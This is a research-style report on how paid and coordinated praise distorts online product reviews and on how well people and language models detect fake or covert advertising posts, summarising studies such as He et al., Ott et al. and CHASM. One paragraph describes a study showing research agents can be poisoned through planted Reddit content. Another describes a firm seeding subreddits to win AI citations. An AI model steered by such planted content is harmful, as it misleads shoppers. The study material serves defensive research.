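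Reddit's Moderator Code of Conduct has a rule headed "Moderate with Integrity". In Lofgren's paraphrase, moderators can't accept compensation for basic moderating tasks, so that companies can't pay them off. A moderator who takes money from a purifier company to delete complaints clearly breaks this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a moderator who owns part of a competing business, since nobody pays for any particular deletion. Lofgren argues that the rising value of the moderator's shares should count as compensation, but concedes that the decision isn't his. A moderator can therefore have a strong commercial interest without obviously breaking the rule, so the rule doesn't assure shoppers that moderators are independent.

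Sometimes a platform gives moderators a financial interest in what their forum discusses. Members of r/CryptoCurrency could earn and trade a token called MOON under a Reddit rewards scheme. Protos' *Reddit mods fired over suspected MOON token insider trading* reports that in 2023 the community removed moderators amid allegations that they had sold their tokens minutes before Reddit announced the end of the scheme. They were accused of trading on inside information, not of skewing discussion.

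*Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) is an unusually frank account of a company running its own forums. Tousseyn's employer, OtterlyAI, which sells a tool that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, built four subreddits for a sixty-day experiment and supplied the engagement itself. The subreddits had only 1,485 subscribers in total, but by the company's count they drew 474 AI citations before Reddit deleted all four for content manipulation. As with the agency founder who spoke to Bloomberg, Tousseyn's admission that the effort failed is more credible than the citation count.

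### How honest reports become skewed

Removing every moderator with a conflict of interest would still leave a biased sample of reports, even if each one were true, because people with strong feelings are more likely to write. Suppose 1,000 people buy a purifier, and 250 are delighted, 650 find it acceptable and 100 are disappointed. If 10% of the first group, 2% of the second and 12% of the third post a review, the site receives 25, 13 and 12 reviews respectively. Buyers who find the purifier acceptable make up 65% of owners but 26% of reviewers, while disappointed buyers make up 10% of owners and 24% of reviewers.

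Star ratings on shopping sites often follow a roughly J-shaped distribution, with many five-star reviews, a smaller cluster at one star and few in between. The average rating can therefore describe an experience that few owners had. Selection also happens when people decide what to buy. People who can't stand noise tend not to buy a loud purifier, so its reviews come mostly from people who don't mind noise.

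Sincere reviews can also mislead because of when they were written. A product's first reviewers are often enthusiasts, and they usually write in the first few weeks, so they can't report a fault that appears after fourteen months. Praise can also become outdated when the product changes. In one archived thread, a prospective student asked about the bootcamp App Academy, and the r/codingbootcamp moderator answered that the school had sold its brand about a year earlier, so anything said about it before then was irrelevant. If he was right, every earlier review could have been honest and still have told the student nothing about the course now on sale.

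People have reasons to defend what they've bought. Someone who has spent $700 on a purifier would rather not conclude that the $200 model was just as good, and few owners have run the two side by side. Some become devoted fans of the kind Vijeh couldn't tell from paid posters. The difference may matter less to a shopper than it seems, since a fan who has owned only one brand can't say how it compares with the others.

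Gifts and commissions can influence honest reviewers too. An affiliate code is a link or discount code that earns its owner a commission when someone uses it to buy. A reviewer with a code may sincerely believe the recommendation, but earns nothing for writing that the reader's old purifier is good enough. Free samples add a selection effect, because a company can keep sending products to the people who liked the last one. Disclosure tells readers about the tie, but they still don't see the reviews that other people would have written if they had kept receiving samples.

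Forum members also copy one another. A newcomer asks which purifier to buy, gets the forum's usual answer, buys it and recommends it to the next newcomer without trying any others. Some members recommend the favourite without owning it. A dozen members who repeat the usual answer therefore haven't made a dozen separate comparisons. Votes reinforce the habit. The moderator who exposed Quickmeme's voting said that five or six early downvotes were enough to ruin a post's chances of reaching a large audience. Honest early voters can bury a useful complaint in the same way.

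### Star ratings against laboratory tests

In *Navigating by the stars*, de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) compared Amazon user ratings with scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that buys and tests products, to see how far the ratings reflect quality. Their data covered 1,272 products in 120 categories where shoppers broadly agree on what makes one product better than another. A laboratory score means little where tastes differ, as with perfume or novels.

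The two measures agreed poorly. CU Boulder (2016), the university where de Langhe worked, reports that the product with the higher user rating did better in the objective tests only 57% of the time. Choosing at random would be right 50% of the time. User ratings also failed to predict resale prices, which de Langhe expected to be higher for products that perform well and last.

Small samples explain part of this. If individual ratings typically vary by about 1.2 stars around the mean, an average of 25 ratings has a standard error of about 0.24 stars, so a purifier with 4.4 stars is not reliably better than one with 4.2. More reviews wouldn't fix every problem, because de Langhe and colleagues also found higher ratings for more expensive products. An earlier version of *Navigating by the Stars* reported that consumers believe ratings reflect value, meaning quality minus price. If ratings did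 reflect value, a high price should lower a product's rating unless its quality made up for it. Perhaps buyers take the price as a sign of quality, or those who paid more are more eager to believe they chose well.

The study doesn't separate sincere users' errors from the effect of fake Amazon reviews, so it can't show how much closer the two measures would be without the fakes. It also covers average stars rather than written comments. A review that mentions a rattling fan contains information that the average omits, so an assistant that reads the text could in principle do better than 57%. The study gives no evidence on whether any assistant does.

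The findings were contentious from the start and drew three published commentaries, by Itamar Simonson, by Russell Winer and Peter Fader, and by Robert Kozinets. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) responded to all three in *Star Wars*. Simonson praised their diligence but thought they had overstated their conclusions. He argued that reviews gather word of mouth and often greatly improve people's ability to judge quality, and that only a small minority of shoppers consult Consumer Reports.

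Simonson has a point about the alternatives, since a shopper whose only other source is the manufacturer's description may be better off with a rating that is right 57% of the time. Owners and laboratories can also reasonably disagree when they care about different things. A tester might care most about how fast a purifier clears smoke from a sealed room, and an owner about whether it is quiet enough for a baby to sleep. This defends ratings as a record of satisfaction, but it is a weaker defence when a shopper or an assistant treats 4.6 stars as evidence that the purifier cleans the air well.

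### What owners can and can't know

Owners are good witnesses to what they can see, hear and feel. They can report that a purifier whines on its lowest setting, that a shoe runs narrow, or that the company took six weeks to answer an email. A laboratory may test one unit for a few days, whereas owners use hundreds for years, including in damp flats and homes with cats. Forum testimony may well be better evidence than a test score about noise in a real bedroom, awkward controls and how a company handles warranty claims.

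An owner whose fan stops working knows that it failed, but not how often that model fails. Thirty reports of failure would be alarming for a model that sold 500 units and unremarkable for one that sold 50,000, and forum threads rarely include sales figures. A thread can still show what kind of failure to expect. If many owners who don't know one another describe the same hinge cracking, the hinge is probably weak, even if the failure rate is unknown.

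Buyers can't judge some qualities of a product even after using it. Economists call these credence qualities, and the purity and long-term safety of peptides are examples. A user can describe a sore injection site, but feeling fine for three months is little evidence that the vial was pure or that the peptide is safe over ten years. Even an air purifier's main function is partly a credence quality, because owners can't see whether it removes fine particles. They may judge it by the smell of the room, or by an allergy that was about to improve with the season.

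Claims about what caused an improvement are the hardest for users to get right, because they require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A bootcamp graduate with a new job, for example, can only guess whether the course produced it. In the Codesmith dispute, one former student wrote that the course had changed their life, and there is no reason to doubt their sincerity. But Lofgren, who admires the school, attributes its results largely to strict admissions and the strong job market of 2019–2022. The moderator, who does not admire the school and agrees with Lofgren on very little else, argues that success depends more on the student than on the bootcamp.

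The problem is worse with supplements. People tend to try a sleep remedy when they are sleeping unusually badly, and a bad spell often ends by itself. They may also change their bedtime or drink less coffee in the same week. Expecting to sleep better can change how they feel in the morning, which is one form of the placebo effect. A controlled trial deals with these problems by giving some participants a dummy pill and comparing the groups, but a forum thread has no comparison group.

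Reports of harm can justify acting on less evidence than reports of benefit. If one person reports a rash after taking a supplement, that can be a good reason to stop taking it or to investigate, even without proof that the supplement caused the rash, because waiting for proof could hurt someone. One person's report of sleeping better is a much weaker reason to start taking a supplement.

Suppose 1,000 people try a sleeping pill with no active ingredient, and 300 of them are sleeping better a month later. If a fifth of those 300 write about it on a forum, and a twentieth of the other 700 do, the forum gets 60 success stories and 35 disappointed reports. Nobody was paid to write any of them, so removing every shill post would still leave the thread 63% favourable.

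## What signals separate independent praise from paid or coordinated praise?

A paid comment can match an honest one word for word, so the better clues are usually in the account's other posts or in what similar accounts did that week. Each clue can have an innocent explanation, and advertisers can pay to avoid leaving most of them. An assistant that reads only a search snippet misses nearly all of these clues.

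### Wording and account history

Wording is the only clue that every snippet includes. Advertisers need the product's name on the page, so planted comments tend to give it in full and tie it to a problem the product solves, sometimes clumsily. In *Using Graph Analysis with Neo4j to Spot Astroturfing on Reddit*, rmoff (2025) invents a thread where someone asks for the best tool for getting a nail into wood. One user suggests a hammer. Another account then praises ACME Corp's screwdriver, claiming that its handle hits nails very well if you hold it by the blade.

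In Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews?*, Brett Hollenbeck, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, points out that people who write fake Amazon reviews have a strong financial incentive to get past the company's filter, so they write something that seems authentic. He thinks this is why many detectors trained on text don't work well. Independent praise can also be mistaken for paid praise, because a customer delighted with a new purifier may well give the exact model number and call it life-changing.

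A snippet also leaves very little wording to judge. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. By default, these agents got only about 25 words from each Reddit result because Reddit blocks their simple page requests. The paper also found that lightweight checks for unusual text did not reliably identify planted passages.

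An account's other posts can reveal far more than the thread itself. *How Sellers Game Reddit to Control What AI Recommends*, an article on the e-commerce blog My Wife Quit Her Job, describes asking ChatGPT for an electric toothbrush and getting a link to a casual, detailed Reddit thread full of "lol". Nothing in the thread looked suspicious, but everything the user had posted recommended a product, including pillows, dash cams and foot massagers. This is a single anecdote and doesn't prove that anyone paid for the posts, but few ordinary users post only product recommendations.

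Advertisers can get around this by paying for accounts with more history. In September 2026, Vijeh found a vendor, REDCmts, selling Reddit comments from "real, aged accounts" for $9.99 each or $699.99 per hundred. At the bulk price of about $7 a comment, the profit from selling one extra purifier could pay for several more comments.

An account's public history may be incomplete, because Reddit has let users hide posts and comments from their profiles since June 2025. Social Media Today reports that a community's moderators can still see a user's full history for 28 days after the user posts or comments there. In PPC Land's *Reddit profile privacy feature enables bot farms to conceal spam operations*, several moderators say that automated accounts exploit the setting, and one wanted Reddit to reserve it for accounts at least a year old. But many people have ordinary reasons to hide their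 history. For example, someone who asks about air purifiers in one forum may not want its members to see their questions about depression in another.

Reddit can see much more evidence than any reader. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) describes a 2021 display error that briefly revealed the reasons behind automatic removals in small forums lyra moderated. They included the account's age, its karma (roughly, its net votes from other users), the number of reports against it, its internet provider and email domain, and technical fingerprints of the browser and connection. Those records might link thirty supposed purifier owners who all post from one office, even if their accounts look unrelated in public. The leak is five years old, and Engadget reports that Reddit now uses language models to look for suspicious activity from the moment someone creates an account.

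An assistant might know a source's track record and still make poor use of it. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters could identify the source with the better track record almost every time, but swapping the sources' records changed their final choices by at most 4 percentage points. Other models that were about as good at recognising the better source relied on the records much more.

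### Votes, removals and declared interests

Votes can work as a signal because members who know a product may downvote a silly claim. Sellers defeat this by buying votes. Reddit revokes many of these votes but, according to PPC Land, only after inauthentic accounts have cast them. A planted comment may therefore have a high score for a while, and an assistant using a copy of the page saved during that time could receive the inflated score. A search snippet may not include a score.

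A moderator's removal of a planted comment is stronger evidence, but a reader seldom benefits from it. An assistant that opens the thread afterward won't see the comment or learn that the brand was caught planting praise. The moderator may also remove the comment after an assistant has already used it.

Not all removed comments are paid. Spam filters can catch a new member's honest first review, and lyra's app normally explained automatic removals to moderators with only the word "Auto". A moderator can't tell from that word whether the filter caught a campaign or made a mistake.

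A declared interest, such as a job at the company being praised, is the easiest signal to interpret because people have little reason to invent one. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) names Sonos, GM, Spotify, Fidelity and Wayfair among the companies that answer customers on Reddit or correct claims about themselves. A reader can give little weight to a Sonos employee's praise for a Sonos speaker and still trust that employee's instructions for resetting it.

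A declaration of affiliation identifies only the sellers who choose to make one. Anyone can type "not affiliated, just a happy customer", so a denial is very weak evidence of independence, and we would expect both honest owners and shills to say nothing. Even a proper declaration may not reach the assistant. It might be in the username, on the profile or in the first line of a long comment, while the search engine excerpts a later passage that matches the shopper's question.

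### Timing and links between accounts

The remaining clues come from comparing accounts. Independent buyers of a purifier seldom all post praise on the same afternoon. *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection*, a research survey, describes a study that found fake reviewers tend to review the same set of products within a short period. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) used synchronised posting to find clusters of accounts, one of which appeared to be a coordinated marketing campaign. The largest cluster promoted a political candidate, and the timing of its posts revealed accounts that a search for shared links had missed.

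A rigid posting schedule can also be a sign of coordination. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examined 734,173 coordinated accounts on X that posted mostly commercial material, almost 97% of which X had already suspended. The suspended accounts were newer and shorter-lived than the rest, and they posted on more rigid schedules. The difference in lifespan is partly a result of the suspensions themselves. The remaining accounts may include people who were never part of a campaign, as well as operators who disguised theirs better.

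Advertisers can evade timing checks by spreading posts out. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks*, note that reviewer groups organise through private channels outside the shopping site and may target the same product at different times to look natural. Real owners can also post in a burst. If a popular video recommends a purifier during a sale, forty people may buy it that day and post about it the following week. A snippet doesn't help distinguish these owners from a coordinated group, because it comes with at most one date for the whole page.

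Who replies to whom can also reveal coordination. rmoff loaded several subreddits into a graph database, which stores accounts, posts and the connections between them. In one subreddit, which rmoff doesn't name, three users took turns writing posts, and another of the three generally left the only comment. In r/apacheflink, a forum about data software, by contrast, most users only replied and some only started threads. The trio's exchanges look staged, though three friends trying to get a quiet forum going might post in much the same way. An assistant that opened just one of their threads would see a question and a helpful answer, and would miss the pattern.

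### Amazon products with the same reviewers

The best evidence on links between accounts comes from Amazon, where researchers watched sellers buy reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied the large private Facebook groups where much of this trade took place. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) tried to identify the products whose sellers bought reviews. It found about 23 of these Facebook groups on a typical day in 2020, with an average of 16,000 members and 568 review requests a day. Most sellers refunded the price of the product after the buyer posted a five-star review, and some added a commission.

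Research assistants randomly sampled roughly 1,500 products from these groups. For comparison, the team collected 2,714 competing products that appeared in the same Amazon searches. It then built a network linking products that shared at least one reviewer.

In a network linking Amazon products that share a reviewer, products that bought reviews were tightly clustered. An ordinary product's reviewers come from Amazon's many millions of customers and have little else in common. Sellers who buy reviews draw on a much smaller pool of people, who also review the products of other sellers who do the same. The most useful measure was the clustering coefficient. For a given product, this is the share of pairs among the products linked to it that are also linked to each other.

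He et al. trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest, once with each kind of information alone and once with all of it combined.

| Information used | Accuracy | Review buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer network | 82.1% | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Ratings, dates and other metadata | 81.1% | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Review text | 77.0% | 55.9% | 7.1% |
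| Images | 59.9% | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| All of these | 86.0% | 83.2% | 11.9% |

The network of shared reviewers was the best signal, but only slightly better than metadata such as the share of five-star ratings and the gaps between reviews. The stronger argument for using the network is that it is harder to evade. A seller can easily ask reviewers to change their wording or post more slowly, but would need to find new reviewers for every product to avoid detection through the network. Two network measures alone gave 81.2% accuracy. The text classifier missed nearly half the products with purchased reviews, although it also wrongly flagged the fewest products.

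Suppose that 50 of 1,000 purifiers have bought reviews. At these error rates, the network classifier would catch about 40 of them and wrongly flag about 153 of the other 950, so nearly four in five flagged purifiers would have no bought reviews. The true share might be somewhat lower, because the team could not rule out that some of the comparison products had bought reviews too. He and colleagues suggest that Amazon make suspected products less visible in its search results rather than ban them, since a mistaken ban would do a lot of harm. Bans could also tempt sellers to buy fake reviews for their competitors.

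The team then tried the idea on Amazon's whole home and kitchen category, which had about 65,000 products, 11 million reviews and 6.1 million reviewers. It had no list of known fake-review buyers this time, so it used an algorithm to sort the products into 20 groups by their metadata and network measures. Two of the groups held only 3.4% of the products but about 70% of those the earlier classifier identified as buyers. This result is encouraging but somewhat circular, because the classifier relied on the same kinds of measures as the grouping algorithm. Hollenbeck told UCLA Anderson Review that Amazon could run a similar analysis.

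Zhang, Huang and colleagues later built on this finding with a new network method for detecting groups of fake reviewers. They reported accuracy of up to 89.8% on Amazon data and 88.3% on data from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 82.1% because the data and the task differ, but they suggest that reviewer networks are useful beyond the original 1,500 products. The team also notes that older methods are weak on newly launched products, which have so few reviews that there is hardly any network to examine and a fake group can quickly dominate the early ratings.

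An assistant answering a question about purifiers can't do any of this from a handful of search results, because it would need the review histories of thousands of accounts. Even with those histories, a seller on Reddit could avoid the pattern by using each account for only one client. The method ought to catch accounts like the toothbrush one, which had promoted many unrelated products.

### Brand regulars in the knife forums

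Vijeh's knife study is the closest thing to a similar test on Reddit. Its main result was that the 49 accounts most attached to particular brands made 11.3% of all brand mentions in buying threads, compared with the 7.9% expected by chance.

Vijeh used the vendors' own sales pages to decide in advance what signs a paid campaign should leave. He expected a few accounts to write too many of the recommendations and to name one brand nearly every time. He also expected those accounts to be new or have hidden histories, have little standing in the forum, post mostly about knives, and link to shops.

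Vijeh used a small language model to pick out brand names and a list of phrases such as "should I buy" to identify buying threads. He scored the 987 people with at least ten comments by how often they named a brand, with extra weight for repeating the same one, and took the top 49. Because repeating one brand raised a person's score, that repetition can't count as a finding about the 49. The shuffling test checked whether these people appeared in buying threads more often than their overall posting would explain.

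Vijeh's test showed the 49 accounts clearly exceeding their expected share of mentions only on the second attempt. His software had been saving comments soon after each post appeared, before most of the recommendations came in. With about 800 mentions, the accounts' share was 7.6% against an expected 7.1%, which could easily be luck. He then collected comments again from 3,607 posts that were more than two days old, which raised the total from 21,673 to 51,129. Collecting the missing comments was sensible, but repeating a test after it has found nothing makes a chance result more likely. The result for a single brand, 31% against 8%, needs similar care, because checking more brands makes it more likely that at least one will stand out by luck.

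The accounts had long, varied histories similar to those of a comparison group, which didn't fit the profile of a cheap campaign. Payment would have been a much better explanation if the accounts had been three weeks old and had discussed only one knife maker. Vijeh says that public Reddit data can't show why the recommendations are concentrated. Other people can recompute the buying-thread figures from his published data, but they can't check the account histories because he won't release the usernames.

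### What twelve favourable comments are worth

A shopper can estimate how much praise is worth without knowing which comments are planted. Suppose purifier A has twelve favourable comments and purifier B has five. Before reading them, the shopper thinks each purifier is as likely to be good as bad, and each independent favourable comment doubles the odds that a purifier is good. Twelve independent comments would multiply the odds by 2¹², or 4,096, making A almost certainly good. Five would multiply them by 32, making B about 97% likely to be good.

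Now suppose that nine of A's comments would have appeared whatever its quality. They aren't evidence that the purifier is good, so only three count and the factor falls to 8. A is now about 89% likely to be good, and B is ahead. The effect is the same whether the nine commenters were paid or are forum members repeating the usual recommendation without having tried the purifier.

Usually nobody knows how many comments are planted, but a shopper might guess at a rate. Let q be the chance that any given commenter is a plant who always praises the product. A genuine user praises a good product with probability a and a bad one with probability b. One favourable comment then multiplies the odds that the product is good by the likelihood ratio:

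((1 − q)a + q) / ((1 − q)b + q)

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing praise if the product is good divided by the chance if it is bad. Suppose genuine users praise a good purifier 80% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. With no paid commenters, the ratio is 0.8/0.4, or 2. If half the commenters are paid and always praise the product, the ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29.

| Share of commenters who are plants | Factor for one favourable comment | Factor for twelve |
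|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 4,096 |
| 10% | 1.78 | about 1,030 |
| 25% | 1.55 | about 186 |
| 50% | 1.29 | about 20 |
| 75% | 1.12 | about 4 |

A small share of planted commenters does little harm here, since a factor of 1,030 is still overwhelming. When half are planted, twelve comments are weaker evidence than five from a forum with no plants. Here q is the share of commenters who are planted, and the planted share of the praise is higher because plants never complain. With half the commenters planted, 56% of the praise for a good purifier is fake, compared with 71% for a bad one.

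The formula assumes that good and bad sellers plant comments equally often. If only bad sellers plant comments, and their plants make up more than two-thirds of the commenters, the ratio drops below 1 and a favourable comment is a reason to avoid the purifier.

The table also treats commenters as independent, but real campaigns post in batches. Suppose it is equally likely that one agency wrote all twelve comments or that twelve genuine users did. The factor for the whole set is then only about 1.07, so the comments provide almost no evidence that the purifier is good. This is because twelve genuine users would rarely all praise even a good purifier; the chance is 0.8¹², or about 7%. A couple of complaints among the twelve would make the praise more believable, since an agency would be unlikely to write them.

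Complaints also keep their value as evidence better than praise does. If plants only ever praise, every complaint comes from a genuine user and divides the odds that the product is good by three (0.2/0.6), however many plants there are. Cancelling one complaint takes between one and two favourable comments in a forum without plants, but more than four if half the commenters are plants.

This holds only if nobody plants complaints about competitors. On Amazon, He and colleagues saw sellers buy only positive reviews. A fake negative review probably costs more, because the seller has to pay the full price of the rival's product, and some of the benefit goes to other competitors. A Reddit commenter can attack a purifier without buying anything, so a hostile comment there doesn't have to cost more than a friendly one.

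## How well do people and models spot paid posts from their content?

An assistant that receives only a snippet must judge a post almost entirely by its content. Experiments on judging content cover three tasks that people often confuse: telling invented reviews, by people who never used the product, from real ones; telling machine-written text from human text; and telling paid posts from unpaid ones. Spotting astroturfing requires the third skill, and being good at either of the others may not help much with it.

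A purifier owner who gets a $50 voucher for posting may write a true review entirely in her own words, and even a perfect detector of invented reviews would pass it. A customer with shaky English may ask ChatGPT to tidy up a genuine complaint about the purifier's fan, which a perfect detector of machine-written text would flag.

### Invented hotel reviews

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, commissioned fake reviews so they could be sure those reviews were fake. They paid 400 online workers a dollar each to imagine working in a hotel's marketing department and write a realistic, favourable review as if they were a guest. The reviews covered 20 popular Chicago hotels. For comparison, the team took 400 five-star reviews of the same hotels from TripAdvisor, excluding those by first-time reviewers, which were more likely to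 be spam.

Three students judged 160 of these reviews, half of them invented. They were right about 62%, 57% and 53% of them, and only the best student did significantly better than guessing. All three were too trusting, and one labeled fewer than 12% of the reviews as invented. They also barely agreed with each other, with an agreement score of 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement.

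A classifier trained on word pairs and counts of psychologically meaningful words correctly distinguished real hotel reviews from invented ones 89.8% of the time, on hotels it hadn't seen in training. Real guests wrote more about physical details such as the bathroom, the floor and the location. The invented reviews used superlatives and "I" more often, and said more about husbands and vacations. The word "Chicago" was also a sign that a review was invented, perhaps because the writers, who had seen only the hotel's website, had little else to mention.

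That score comes from fake reviews written by people who had half an hour and were paid a dollar, so it is weaker evidence about professional shills. In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) tried the same method on Yelp reviews of Chicago hotels and restaurants, treating reviews hidden by Yelp's filter as fake. On favourable reviews of popular hotels, which closely matched the original set-up, accuracy was only 67.6%. Their version of the classifier scored 88.8% on the original data, so poor programming doesn't explain the drop.

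Mukherjee and colleagues then compared the vocabulary of the two collections. The workers paid a dollar a review used noticeably different words from real guests, but the reviewers whom Yelp had filtered wrote much like other Yelp reviewers. Reviewers' behaviour distinguished filtered from unfiltered Yelp reviews far better than wording did, with 86% accuracy. However, Yelp's decisions may not reliably show which reviews are fake. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the filter's mistakes, and behaviour may predict the filter's decisions simply because the filter uses behaviour.

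Language models can do worse than older classifiers at detecting deceptive reviews. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), four language models with no training for the task averaged an F1 score of 0.48 on deceptive reviews, and the best reached 0.59. A traditional classifier scored 0.88. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of fakes caught) and precision (the share of flags that are correct), so a low value of either pulls it down. The models did better when their instructions described language patterns typical of deceptive and genuine reviews.

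New kinds of reviews remain a problem for trained classifiers too. *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model only when its classifier is uncertain, putting the chance of a fake between 30% and 70%. About 48% of reviews from an unfamiliar domain fell in that range, and further training cut the share to about 21%.

### Reviews written by ChatGPT

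The best-known recent experiment, *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), is about machine-written text. It used 50 product reviews, half chosen at random from Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and half written by OpenAI's ChatGPT-o1. The team studied the length, slang, punctuation and spelling mistakes of real reviews, and then told the model to imitate them, with about five mistakes for every ten reviews.

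The 288 participants were British adults with an average age of 47. They read all 50 reviews in random order alongside the product information, imagining that they worked in quality assurance at Amazon, and judged whether each was real or fake. They were right 50.8% of the time, which is about chance. Their average confidence rating was 67, and more confident participants were no more accurate. Younger participants did slightly better, but familiarity with language models didn't help.

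Seven language models, all near the top of a public leaderboard in March 2025, then judged the same reviews three times each.

| Judge | Human reviews called real | ChatGPT reviews called fake |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65.8% | 35.8% |
| ChatGPT-o1 | 100% | 1.3% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 89.3% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 86.7% | 8.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking | 84.0% | 9.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 80.0% | 6.7% |
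| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 30.7% |

No model did meaningfully better than guessing. Grok-3 labeled every review real, and ChatGPT-o1 flagged its own writing once in 75 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 caught 31% of the machine-written reviews but also flagged 61% of the human ones, so it was right only about 35% of the time. For most models, the overall accuracy that Meng and colleagues report differs slightly from the accuracy implied by the separate rates for human and machine-written reviews. The gap is larger for Gemma, with 35.6% reported and about 43% implied.

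People and models made different mistakes. People were suspicious of high star ratings. They were more likely to catch a machine-written review if it was glowing, but also more likely to reject a glowing review by a human, and they were easily fooled by fake complaints. This is more a bias against praise than an ability to spot fakes, and it would lead them to doubt an honest, delighted purifier owner as much as a shill.

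The models, by contrast, tended to call long, detailed reviews real, so they did better on long human reviews and worse on long machine-written ones. This especially hurt their accuracy here because ChatGPT's reviews averaged 66 words and the Amazon reviews 36. The difference in length wasn't statistically significant, but with 25 reviews of each kind, only a large difference would have been.

Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need to verify purchases, since neither people nor models can reliably identify fake reviews from the text. Their evidence is narrower than the paper's subtitle, which calls fake reviews "indistinguishable to humans and machines". They tested only 50 reviews, one model wrote all the fakes, and newer models have replaced all seven that judged them. The experiment also provides little evidence about spotting paid reviews, because "real" meant only that a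 person had written the review. Sellers may well have paid for some of the 25 real reviews, which came from Amazon.

Specialised detectors of machine-written text that were trained on news articles or essays do worse on conversational text such as Reddit comments, according to *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of machine-generated text on Reddit. Its researchers knew of no large labelled set of Reddit text for retraining them, and chose Fast-DetectGPT, which needs no such training.

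*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) ran Fast-DetectGPT and another detector, Binoculars, on 223,775 Reddit comments. In comments, Fast-DetectGPT reliably detected only GPT-4o's writing, and Binoculars only GPT-4o's and Claude Sonnet 4's. The study found no sign that machine-written comments had increased faster in communities where people seek information than in others. That is mildly reassuring, but both detectors might miss comments a seller generated with a more recent model.

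### Covert advertisements on Rednote

*CHASM* comes much closer to the question of payment. It contains 4,992 posts, with their images and comments, from the Chinese platform Rednote (Xiaohongshu). The researchers collected them in September and October 2024 and left out anything marked as sponsored. Of the posts, 612 (12.3%) are labelled "covert advertisement". Another 1,127 mention products but count as ordinary sharing, which makes the test harder and more realistic than one where only the advertisements mention products.

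Five students who used Rednote every day did the labelling. One student first decided whether a post concerned a product or service at all. If it did, three students voted on whether it was an advertisement. Their guidelines listed typical evidence:

- a price, a purchase link or directions to a shop, sometimes hidden in an image or a comment
- an invitation to send a private message or join a group
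- replies from other users calling the post an advertisement
- a focus on one product or brand, with exaggerated praise and few drawbacks

Nobody checked for payments, so the students had to infer from what they could see whether an author meant to earn money from the brand. They could label an unpaid fan's post an "advertisement" because it included a price and a link, and miss a paid owner's post because it mentioned two drawbacks and had no link. The most skilful shill posts are the most likely to be mislabelled, and a detector that correctly flagged a mislabelled one would be scored as wrong.

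The researchers checked the labels for consistency. They agreed on answers to 50 test questions, then hid the questions among the posts. Individual students matched those answers 78% of the time, and the voting system raised this to 94%. Before voting, the students' agreement score was 0.65, far above the 0.11 among Ott and colleagues' judges. Guidelines help people agree on what looks like an advertisement, but that agreement doesn't show who paid for it.

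The team tested 15 models. The table's figures for false positives (ordinary posts wrongly flagged) are calculated from the reported rates and the share of advertisements in the dataset.

| Model | Advertisements caught | Flags that were correct | Ordinary posts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 46.4% | about 13% | 0.597 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.1% | 27.3% | about 34% | 0.422 |
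| Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown examples | 98.4% | 36.4% | about 24% | 0.531 |
| DeepSeek-V3, shown examples | 60.7% | 57.8% | about 6% | 0.592 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8% | 47.3% | about 6% | 0.421 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on CHASM | 73.2% | 78.3% | about 3% | 0.756 |

Among models given no training or examples, GPT-4o had the best F1, but more than half of its flags were wrong. With examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed almost no paid posts but flagged about a quarter of ordinary ones. Training made the biggest difference. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, overtook GPT-4o after training on labelled posts, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. It presumably learned, in part, what these five students considered an advertisement, so it might score lower on another platform with other judges.

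The wording of the instructions may explain some of the untrained models' false positives. The researchers asked whether a post had "persuasive content encouraging shopping", which also describes plenty of sincere recommendations, such as an unpaid owner writing "buy this purifier, you won't regret it". When they added the annotators' criteria to the instructions, GPT-4o's precision rose only to 48%, and its recall fell to 67%. But the longer instructions still began with the question about persuasion, so the researchers never tested simply asking whether the poster had a stake in the product.

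The researchers also sorted errors by cause. In 22 of 46 errors by GPT-4o, the model flagged a post without sufficient evidence, and 6 of those posts had nothing to do with a product. Models wrongly flagged ordinary posts such as a recommendation of a novelist and a request for advice on an outfit. Another 10 of GPT-4o's errors were missed clues, 8 of them in the comments. A typical clue was a comment asking readers to send a private message.

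Training cut the small Qwen model's unfounded flags from 38 to 6. Missed clues in the comments fell from 26 to 12 and became its most common error. The trained model's performance fell noticeably when the researchers retrained it without the comments or without the images, both of which an assistant usually lacks when it works from a snippet of a forum thread.

### Instagram posts with the disclosure removed

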